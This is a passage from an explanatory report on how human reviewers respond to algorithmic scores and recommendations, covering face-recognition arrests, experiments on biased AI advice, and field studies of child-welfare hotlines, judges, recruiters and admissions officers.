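Even complete figures can mislead if the denominator is wrong. Police in Western Australia reported eight incorrect alerts from a trial of live face recognition that scanned more than 905,000 faces. Those errors were 0.0009% of the faces scanned, but 3.8% of the 209 alerts. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the second figure. To calculate a similar rate for American arrests, researchers would need a representative sample of cases that began with a face search, and a way to check each one with evidence that didn't depend on the suspect's looks.

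### What the court hears

Rouse argues that lineups hide the algorithm from the courts, and calls this "witness-washing". The police use an algorithm to find a suspect, a witness then picks the suspect from a lineup, and the prosecution presents only the witness's identification.

His example is *Lynch v. State*, a Florida drugs case. Undercover detectives had bought cocaine from a man and taken his picture, and a face search suggested Willie Lynch. At the trial, one detective testified that he had obtained the name through investigation and then recognised Lynch in a database. The face search came to light only because Florida, unusually, lets defendants question witnesses under oath before trial. During that questioning, the analyst said the software had given Lynch's photograph one star, but she didn't know how many stars were possible or what one star meant.

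Judges and jurors who don't know about a search have no reason to give an identification less weight. In the invented lineup, they would use the ratio of 6 instead of the correct 1.5. They also wouldn't know that the software had returned other people who looked like the culprit, whom the defence might have named as possible suspects.

It is unclear how often this happens. Rouse writes that prosecutors have presented tens or hundreds of thousands of cases in this way, but also that nobody can currently determine how many investigations or trials involved a hidden search. Many searches never lead to a prosecution. Although police began using the technology in 2001, Rouse found only three decisions in which American appeal courts had examined it. In one, a New Jersey court held that Arteaga was entitled to information about the search, but he couldn't get it from the New York police who had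 run the search.

### The reply that a match is only a lead

Police departments say they don't treat a search result as proof. The Michigan State Police print a warning on each result: "It is an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest." The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, which runs the database Jacksonville's deputies used, says results are never "matches" and require independent investigation, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

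This is sound in principle. Detectives also follow up anonymous tips, and an unreliable lead does little harm if they check it properly. But the check they use may itself be unreliable. Detroit's policy had included such a warning since 2019, and the detective in Woodruff's case did use a lineup before the arrest. Detroit's police chief later acknowledged that going straight from a search to a lineup can "taint" the lineup by presenting the person who looks most like the suspect.

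Wessler concludes from the known arrests that the warnings don't work and that cities should ban police from using the technology. The arrests show that a warning can fail, but they can't show how often warnings succeed, because there is no wrongful arrest to report when detectives check a lead and drop it.

Some newer rules are more specific about what counts as a check. Since 2023, Detroit has prohibited arrests based only on a face search and an eyewitness identification. Under a draft standard from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which Fitzgerald quotes, police likewise should not use eyewitness identification alone to corroborate a lead. Inquest cautions that it is unclear how often police follow their departments' rules.

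Evidence about where a suspect was during the crime is a better test, because looking like the culprit doesn't make an innocent person more likely to fail it. In Lipps's case, bank records placed her in Tennessee when the thefts happened in North Dakota. The charges were dropped and she left jail on Christmas Eve 2025, after more than five months in custody.

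## How reviewers respond to biased scores and recommendations in experiments

Reviewers often cannot check a score or a recommendation the way a detective can check a face match against bank records, so they must decide how much to believe it. Experiments can show how people do this, because researchers can give the same case to some people with the advice and to others without it.

Advice can change a decision by three routes. Suppose an officer sees the algorithm's estimate that the boy from Eritrea is 21.

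- The advice may move his estimate of the boy's age above 18, for instance through anchoring.
- It may lower the bar for evidence. He finds the boy's appearance as ambiguous as before, but he would normally want clear signs of adulthood before writing "adult", and now a trace of stubble is enough.
- It may license a preference. He already wanted to treat the boy as an adult and lacked a reason. The 21 gives him one, whereas he would have ignored an estimate of 15.

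The officer writes "adult" however the advice influenced them, so one decision can't show how it did. Each kind of influence produces a different pattern over many decisions. If advice changes people's estimates, their answers shift towards it whichever answer it favours. If it reduces the evidence they require before saying yes, they say yes more often, both rightly and wrongly. If it gives them an excuse to act on a preference they already had, it has more effect when it matches that preference.

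### Moving the estimate

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how far a risk score moves people. They recruited 554 people in the United States online and gave each of them descriptions of 25 real defendants. Participants predicted how likely each defendant was to be rearrested or miss court if released, and earned more for accurate predictions. Some of them also saw the score from Green and Chen's pretrial model. For each defendant,

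influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where r is the score, c is the average prediction of people who didn't see it, and t is the average prediction of people who did. If unaided people say 30%, the score is 50% and people who see the score say 42%, its influence is 0.6.

The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment. This made them more accurate. Among defendants who kept to the terms of their release, unaided participants wrongly rated 17.7% as likely to break them, compared with 14.8% for participants who saw the score. The score alone would have wrongly rated 10.1%.

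Whether a moved estimate reduces a reviewer's bias depends on what the advice contains. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, analysed a reviewer who starts with a mistaken belief about two groups. Suppose she thinks that women score 10 points lower than men on a maths test, when in fact they score the same. In the simplest version of the model, she is equally unsure about both groups, treats them as unrelated and updates by Bayes' rule. If the software tells her only the average score of men and women together, she moves both of her estimates by the same amount, and the gap between them stays at 10 points. If it gives her a separate average for each, then on average

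gap after advice = w × true gap + (1 − w) × believed gap,

where w is the weight she gives to the data. With w at 0.8, the gap falls to 2 points. An algorithm that ignores gender can therefore leave a reviewer's gender bias intact, because its output doesn't contradict her belief.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment, whose results they call preliminary. Participants estimated people's maths scores using the average score of similar test-takers. When the averages combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates overall, although the women had done better. The difference disappeared when participants saw separate averages for men and women. But participants didn't seem to be giving women lower estimates than men with similar profiles. They had misunderstood how education and age relate to maths scores for each gender, so the experiment is stronger evidence of that misunderstanding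 than of prejudice.

Biased advice can also teach people a false pattern. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute report three experiments in which participants did a simulated medical diagnosis task, some with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. Those participants copied the errors and kept making them when they had to continue without the system.

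Staff may therefore keep some of the bias after their agency switches off a biased tool. The agency also can't use them as an unaided comparison group to measure the tool's effect. The unaided phase came soon after the aided one, so these experiments don't show how long the bias would last in an office.

### Lowering the bar for evidence

Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes. The first quantity is sensitivity, d′, and the second is the criterion, c. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H, the share of true cases that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate F, the share of false cases that the person accepts:

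d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher c means a more cautious reviewer.

Suppose two reviewers each examine 100 fraudulent claims and 100 honest ones. They are equally good at telling the two kinds apart, with a d′ of 1.5, but one needs stronger evidence than the other before calling a claim fraudulent.

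| | Cautious reviewer (c = 0.25) | Less cautious reviewer (c = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims caught | 69 | 84 |
| Honest claimants accused | 16 | 31 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 153 | 153 |

A test that measured only accuracy would rate the two reviewers as identical, although one accuses nearly twice as many honest people.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that recommendations can produce this kind of change. They gave 290 people in Britain 20 word puzzles each, asking them to judge whether a particular theme was present among 16 words. One group had no help. Another saw recommendations from GPT-4, which the researchers had calibrated to be right 70% of the time. Two more groups saw a recommendation along with either an explanation or a tool for exploring other interpretations, and the last group had an exploration tool but no recommendation.

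The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. But people who saw only a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower than people who had no help. The criterion was 0.21 lower for those who could also explore alternatives, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. It wasn't significantly lower for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation. If the cautious reviewer in the fraud example lowered her criterion by 0.34, she would catch 80 fraudulent claims instead of 69 and accuse 25 honest claimants instead of 16.

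Benk and Miller interpret the result as a lower standard of evidence, but copying could also explain it. Unaided participants were cautious about saying that a theme was present. If the system marked a theme as present more often than they did, anyone who copied some of its answers would have a lower measured criterion, even if they judged the other puzzles as strictly as before.

They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their experts were lay participants who knew more about this kind of task. That knowledge made them better at recognising real themes but did not affect the criterion, which is reason to doubt that skill alone protects a reviewer. But to show that experts are equally susceptible, a study would have to compare how far the criterion fell among people with more and less knowledge, preferably including professionals.

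Advice can also raise the bar. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, which labelled pairs of faces "same person" or "different people" regardless of the truth, the published rates imply a criterion of about 0.18 without a label, 0.05 with "same person" and 0.27 with "different people". Neither experiment used advice that was biased against a group. But if advice of "fraud" or "match" lowers the bar, an algorithm that gives such advice too readily about one group will lower the bar more often for that group, whose members will then need better evidence in their favour than other people do.

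### Licensing a preference

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, which they call "selective adherence". In the first of their three experiments in the Netherlands, the 605 participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this and also found selective adherence, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

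The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but officials may also differ from the public in other ways, such as training. Later papers tend to cite the second experiment's result without the third's, although the third was conducted with people who make such decisions.

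Green and Chen's data also show an unequal response to risk scores. When the score was higher than participants' unaided prediction, it raised their prediction more for Black defendants than for white defendants. When the score was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a score above the unaided prediction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
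| Participants went above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Participants matched the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Participants went below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

A higher score raised the average prediction by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This small difference wasn't statistically significant when Green and Chen compared averages for each defendant. The difference in influence came from defendants whose score was about 10 points above the unaided prediction.

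Racial preference may explain only part of the pattern. After Green and Chen controlled for defendants' criminal records and other characteristics, race no longer predicted whether participants went above or below the score, though it still predicted how strongly a higher score influenced them. Participants added risk for prior convictions, which the score already included, and Black defendants had more prior convictions on average. A reviewer with no racial preference could also make the mistake of counting convictions twice.

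The score alone had a lower false positive rate than unaided participants, and showing it to participants closed about 39% of that difference for both Black and white defendants. But participants who saw the score still wrongly predicted a violation for 18.3% of Black defendants who didn't commit one, compared with 9.0% of white defendants.

### The European Commission's experiment with 1,411 professionals

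The studies by Green and Chen and by Benk and Miller used members of the public. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested professionals in hiring and lending. The participants received advice from models that the researchers had trained on real behaviour.

In the first stage, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, a task that stood for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay.

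The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried to reweight the training data, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model, but couldn't get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

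In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 used the fair AI and 477 used the generic AI. They saw the same kinds of information about applicants that the generic AI used, and the AI graded each characteristic and the applicant overall. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did in the sums task or how much that applicant repaid. The researchers told them whether the AI took gender and nationality into account, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

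The AI's advice had little influence on the professionals' choices. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. As a result, the AI barely changed how well their chosen applicants performed.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
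| Hiring: correct sums by applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums by applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Unaided professionals did no better than random selection. The AI's advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers didn't test the models on a separate set of applicants. Still, the table shows that the generic AI's preference for men and Germans may partly reflect who did better in this sample, so it isn't necessarily a bias in the sense of systematic error. The experiment is therefore about discrimination, meaning that people's gender or nationality counted against them, whether or not this made the predictions worse.

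#### Effects by gender and nationality

Professionals without an AI slightly favoured women, and with the fair AI this preference disappeared. The report's summary says that the generic AI introduced a bias against women, but in the detailed results it mainly offset the existing preference for women among the professionals as a whole. A clear reversal, from favouring women to favouring men, appeared only among male professionals, and the effect on female professionals was weaker.

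Unaided professionals favoured German candidates on average, mainly because German professionals did. The generic AI made all the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The report is inconsistent about who changed more: in one passage the shift is larger among Italian professionals, who had not disfavoured Italians when unaided, and in another the AI influenced Germans more. The fair AI left the German professionals' preference for Germans unchanged. The model by Gillis and colleagues would predict this, since an AI that ignores nationality gives a German recruiter no new information about Italians. The model doesn't explain why the fair AI reduced the preference for women.

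Advice that the professionals mostly ignored could still increase discrimination because the AI's grades for nationality always favoured the same side, whereas the professionals' other reasons for choosing an applicant did not. A small, consistent bias can change the totals even if it decides few individual cases. A low rate of agreement with an algorithm is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are protecting anyone from it. They may be reducing its bias a little while discarding most of its useful information.

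The generic AI favored men more strongly than it favored Germans, yet its grades for gender had only a marginal effect, while its grades for nationality had a clearer one. Perhaps the professionals were more alert to gender, which they had rated the least important characteristic before they saw any applicants.

#### Whether the AI amplified people's preferences

Before the choices began, the researchers asked the professionals which kinds of applicant they preferred. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues discuss the same experiment in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched those preferences.

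A recruiter who already prefers men will agree with an AI that favours men more often than a colleague who doesn't, even if the AI influences both equally. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the AI made recruiters more willing to act on their preference. If it had done so, a stated preference for men or Germans should have affected choices more strongly with the generic AI than without it. The researchers found no consistent difference. Professionals who said they preferred a group chose it more often, by about the same amount whether they had either AI or no AI.

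The same result counts against a more surprising worry, that a fair AI could make discrimination more precise. In this experiment, professionals with the fair AI didn't discriminate more precisely than those without one. To see how they could have, suppose a recruiter hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better, and the woman deserves a 7 and the man a 6. With an accurate AI, the recruiter sees these scores and hires the man. Without it, the recruiter has to guess, and hires the woman if the guesses are 8 for her and 5 for the man.

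The professionals also rated the generic AI and the fair AI as equally fair, although the researchers had told them how the generic AI worked. How much they said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. In Green and Chen's experiment, by contrast, participants could generally tell how strongly the score had influenced them. An agency might therefore learn something from asking its reviewers how much an algorithm influences them, but comparing their decisions would be safer.

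EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's announcement of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination. The results for nationality support this conclusion well, but those for gender support it mainly for male professionals.

### Why one experiment found 90% and another 55%

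A hiring experiment at the University of Washington found much stronger effects. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations, with white candidates competing against Black, Hispanic or Asian ones. The researchers controlled résumé quality and indicated race through names and group memberships. Some participants decided without AI, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that either had no racial preference or favoured one group to varying degrees.

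Participants chose the groups at about equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a biased AI, they chose the group it favoured in up to about 90% of cases. If the AI favoured that group every time, its recommendations had a gap of 100 percentage points between the groups. A 90% to 10% split in participants' choices is a gap of 80 points, so they removed a fifth of the AI's gap. If the AI favoured the group less consistently, they removed less.

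The Commission's 55% and this 90% measure different things. The 55% is how often professionals chose the applicant with the better overall grade, whatever the reason for the grade. The 90% is how often people chose the favoured racial group when the effect was strongest. The studies' designs also differ in ways that probably changed people's behaviour.

When two candidates are equally qualified, participants have no reason in the résumés to reject the recommendation, and following it seems harmless. The Commission's applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so professionals had other grounds for choosing, even if these didn't help them choose well. Neither experiment let participants learn anything beyond the file, for example by meeting the candidate.

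In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova found that people who could adjust an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to do so when the recommendations were least accurate. In their online prediction task with 292 participants, letting people make adjustments also reduced the overall accuracy of decisions. Participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human 66% of the time, and the option to adjust its recommendations raised that preference by 7 percentage points. Being able to correct an algorithm may therefore make people more willing to accept it, even if they fail to correct its worst recommendations.

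Reviewers may find it easier to notice bias in a list that keeps favouring white candidates than to notice that a numerical prediction is badly wrong. Yet most people in the University of Washington experiment didn't reject the advice even when it was extremely biased. An explicit warning about the generic AI also didn't make the Commission's professionals see it as less fair. Paying attention to their own bias may help reviewers a little. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, bias dropped by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between groups and qualities. Wilson and colleagues make the narrower claim that these participants were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job's status.

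**Feedback.** Professionals whom the Commission's researchers interviewed afterwards complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Without that information, reviewers cannot learn which recommendations to distrust. But feedback may not be enough. Benk and Miller's participants received it during the first ten puzzles. All groups became better at telling real themes from false ones, but people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between the first ten puzzles and the last ten.

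Participants in both experiments had little money at stake. The Commission paid its professionals for choosing well, but the human resources participants earned about €6 on average and the bankers €4.40. Green and Chen's participants could earn a bonus of up to $2. Higher stakes might make people examine advice more carefully, or make them follow it so that they have someone else to blame. Neither experiment varied the pay, so both effects are guesses.

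### What online experiments can't show

These experiments are good at showing cause because the researchers randomly assigned the advice each person saw. A difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to come from the kind of person who chooses to use an algorithm. Such clean comparisons are rare in working agencies. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the University of Washington study, told HCAMag that real-world hiring data is almost impossible to get.

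But the size of an effect in an experiment doesn't transfer to a workplace. Wilson and colleagues chose how biased their simulated AI would be, and the 90% depends on that choice. Green and Chen used members of the public, and a judge who has made thousands of bail decisions might give a score less weight, or more if the court expects judges to rely on it. Even the Commission's professionals weren't doing their normal job. A recruiter who knows how to interview an engineer has no special ability to guess who can add numbers quickly, so her training had little chance to help.

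Participants also know they are being studied, so some may avoid choices that look prejudiced. This could be one reason the Commission's professionals favoured women when they had no AI. If so, the experiment would understate how much biased advice frees people to act on their own preferences, because people who hide a preference from researchers won't act on it even when an algorithm gives them an excuse.

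Online experiments also leave out the organisation in which a reviewer works. In the follow-up interviews, 13 of the Commission's professionals generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and said they needed clearer guidance on when to override an AI. An online participant has no manager to ask why she rejected a recommendation, and no colleague who already knows that the software is unreliable for foreign qualifications. She also makes only 12 or 25 decisions in one sitting, whereas a caseworker may use the same tool every day for years and, over that time, may discover its faults or stop looking for them.

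## How often reviewers overrule algorithms in working agencies

The strongest evidence that people correct an algorithm in their normal jobs comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff decide which reports the county should investigate, or "screen in". In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. A high score means a child is likely to enter foster care or be reported again.

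### When a fault made the scores wrong

After the launch, a technical fault made some database queries return zero for families that did have a record, so staff saw the wrong score for some reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen, using errors that no ethics board would have allowed anyone to create on purpose.

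Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct score. The extra investigations seem to have been well chosen. Of the families investigated in that band, the county offered services to more than half of those whose displayed scores had been too low and to 15% of the others.

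Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if a child's risk score for foster care was 18 or more, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They screened in 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Some of the mislabelled families may have needed a visit anyway because of what the caller had said. Below the top band, there was no clear sign that staff discounted inflated scores.

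Staff could draw on two sources that the faulty score didn't reflect, the caller's allegation and the original records, which still showed the family's history correctly. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this experience helped, but *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later paper on the same fault, found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better for the errors.

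Staff could correct the fault without noticing it, because someone who read the records and formed an opinion would often have reached the right decision whatever score was on the screen. The study is also limited in what it can show about bias. Its "correct" scores are only those the algorithm would have given with the right data, so a bias in the model itself would affect them too.

### The racial gap in Allegheny County

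Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied that kind of bias in a 2022 paper on the same hotline. They compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk. They found that the tool alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

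The county then told the researchers that their data had problems, including ID numbers shared by more than one child, and sent a new dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with the new data.

| Children screened in | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
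| By the tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| By staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The share of the gap removed is 1 − 7.1/17.9, or 60%. With the original data it was 55%.

A critic could read the table less favourably. The 17.9-point gap never occurred, because the county intended the tool to advise staff, not replace them. The gap in actual decisions was almost the same before and after the tool arrived, so staff may have mostly kept their old standards instead of correcting the new score.

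The 60% also depends on the cut-off. Investigating every high-risk child would have meant investigating 58% of all children, far more than staff did. If the tool alone had screened in only the children with the "mandatory" label, the rates would have been 32.5% and 20.8%, a gap of 11.7 points, and staff would have removed 39% of that gap.

The measure also requires comparing only children in similar circumstances, which this comparison doesn't do. Some of the gap could come from real differences in risk, and some from which families callers report. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* attributes the racial gap among children with similar scores to other factors, including how often the fault had affected their scores. The 60% is therefore good evidence that staff didn't adopt the tool's disparity, but weaker evidence that their decisions were fair.

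It is unclear whether staff were also more accurate than the tool. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right 4.5 percentage points more often than staff using it. In the second, it was right 2 points less often, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion. Both analyses measured accuracy by the outcomes the tool was built to predict, although staff also had to consider whether the allegation justified a visit. An investigation can itself lead to a foster placement, which makes the decision to investigate look accurate.

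Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) find that introducing the tool reduced the differences between Black and white children in both screening and removals from home, and their analysis of errors suggests that both groups benefited. Two of the three helped to develop the tool, so they have an interest in the result. Their findings are compatible with those of Stapleton and colleagues, because the tool could have helped staff to slightly narrow the gap in their own decisions while staff avoided the much larger gap that the tool would have produced alone.

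### Two trials in child protection

Comparing results from before and after a tool's launch can confuse the tool's effect with other changes. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and agree which families to investigate. For some households, chosen at random, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the county would remove a child within two years.

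The score summarised records that the teams could mostly look up themselves. It didn't include the new allegation, which the teams heard in full before they opened the score. As their training explained, state law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. A family with a long history and a high score shouldn't get a visit if the new complaint doesn't describe abuse or neglect.

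Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to what had changed. The teams' notes support this explanation but don't prove it.

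The results for fairness are promising but less certain. Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar risk factors. With it, they investigated fewer Black children who had low scores, with no clear increase in harm. But only about 170 of the children (3.6%) were recorded as Black. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

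The county couldn't legally let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if it had. They conclude that the algorithm alone would probably have protected children less well than the teams did with its help, and that it would have put more Hispanic and low-income families under investigation.

The second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score with the usual case records. The children with the highest predicted risk were then more likely to receive services or enter foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little, and the trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Results also improved in the Colorado trial,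 but without more action on high scores.

Caseworkers' conversations help to explain how they can use a score without obeying it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed these conversations word for word. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. One reason they gave for disagreeing with a score was that the algorithm relied too much on the past.

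That is a sensible objection to a model built from old records, and it draws on information the caseworkers had and the model lacked. But people can also find a good reason after deciding, and the transcripts don't establish whether the overrides were accurate or fair. If other caseworkers behave the same way, an algorithm's bias will do little harm when it raises a family's score from 9 to 12, but much more when it raises the score from 16 to 19.

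### Judges who depart from risk scores

Judges often overrule algorithms, with less encouraging results. In 2024 Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac published a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where a tool identified low-risk offenders who might be diverted from prison. According to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time.

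A judge may know things that a risk tool doesn't, such as whether the defendant has shown remorse. But these tools typically do take age into account. A judge who overrides one to be lenient with a 19-year-old may accept that young people reoffend more often and still think they deserve less punishment. That judge is pursuing a different aim rather than correcting the tool's prediction.

Other overrides are harder to defend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that Black defendants in Virginia received longer sentences relative to the tool's advice. Overrides there seem to have made racial fairness worse. Their effect on accuracy is less clear. The tool didn't bring the expected gains in public safety, but Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following it every time would have meant fewer people in prison and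 slightly more reoffending.

A Kentucky reform made an algorithm's recommendation the default in bail decisions. Alex Albright found that judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' account of her work, judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. The racial gap can therefore widen across a state even if no judge treats comparable Black and white defendants differently.

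A study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, shows that information the algorithm lacks can help some judges and mislead others. Judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants when the case file described aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. Judges who did worse were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct.

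The first randomised trial of a risk score in court covered 1,891 cases before a single judge, who followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Using the tool didn't significantly change how often the judge wrongly detained or wrongly released people, and the result was similar across race and gender. The tool alone made more errors than the judge did unaided, so the judge may have prevented some harm by overriding 30% of its recommendations.

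### Recruiters who review a list, then search for themselves

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied what recruiters do with a biased list at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Since 2023 an algorithm has given recruiters there a list of 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters can choose people from the list, search the database of more than 180,000 CVs, or do both. Over 27 months they used the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695.

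Kaya and Bogers took the chance that a woman in the database was chosen and divided it by the chance that a man was. A ratio of 1 means equal chances.

| Who was chosen | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| *Jobs where recruiters used the list* | |
| The algorithm's top candidates, without review | 0.710 |
| People recruiters contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| People they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |
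| Everyone they contacted | 0.854 |
| *Jobs where recruiters skipped the list* | |
| People they found by searching | 0.813 |

Reviewing the list reduced women's shortfall by 28%, from 0.290 to 0.209. Including the later search, recruiters cut the shortfall by half, to 0.146. Much of the improvement therefore came from candidates they had not chosen from the list. A recruiter who could only accept or reject the algorithm's suggestions could not have added these candidates.

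Recruiters and the algorithm could both compare the job advertisement with the CVs in detail. The recruiters' main advantage was access to candidates the algorithm had ranked too low. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention to candidates led to fairer choices, and that recruiters may also have been aiming, consciously or not, for a more varied shortlist. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from the search results, which makes it harder to choose women on purpose, although a CV can still contain clues to gender.

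They also conclude that seeing the list first made the later searches fairer, since the ratio was 0.876 after recruiters had used it and 0.813 when they had skipped it. The data don't establish this. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the industry and the difficulty of the job, so the two sets of jobs may differ. The ratio may also have been higher after recruiters used the list because they had already contacted many suitable men from it, leaving fewer to find in the search.

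The ratio counts everyone with an available CV as a possible candidate for every job, so part of the shortfall may reflect which vacancies employers advertised. Jobindex doesn't learn whom employers hire, so it is also unknown whether recruiters became more accurate. Candidates were slightly more likely to respond positively when the contacted group was more balanced, which gives no sign that fairness made the matches worse.

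### An admissions office that barely reacted to the score

At a selective American university, Lee and colleagues tested whether the particular score shown to admissions officers matters. They trained two models on slightly different years of past admissions decisions. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave 73% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers.

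When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the choice of score had little effect on the officers' decisions. Their data rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point.

Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out large effects, but not an effect big enough to matter to an applicant.

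Admissions officers had recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports, which the models didn't have. They also knew what kind of class the university wanted to assemble. They may have decided independently of the score because they had this information, or because they paid little attention to the score. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether officers improved accuracy, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

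It also can't show whether the officers corrected bias. Both models learned from the same university's past decisions. If those decisions had disadvantaged poorer applicants, both models could score such applicants too low, and switching between the models wouldn't reveal the bias. Even if the officers' decisions didn't change with the model, the officers could still share the bias that both models had learned from earlier officers.

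### What it costs to disagree

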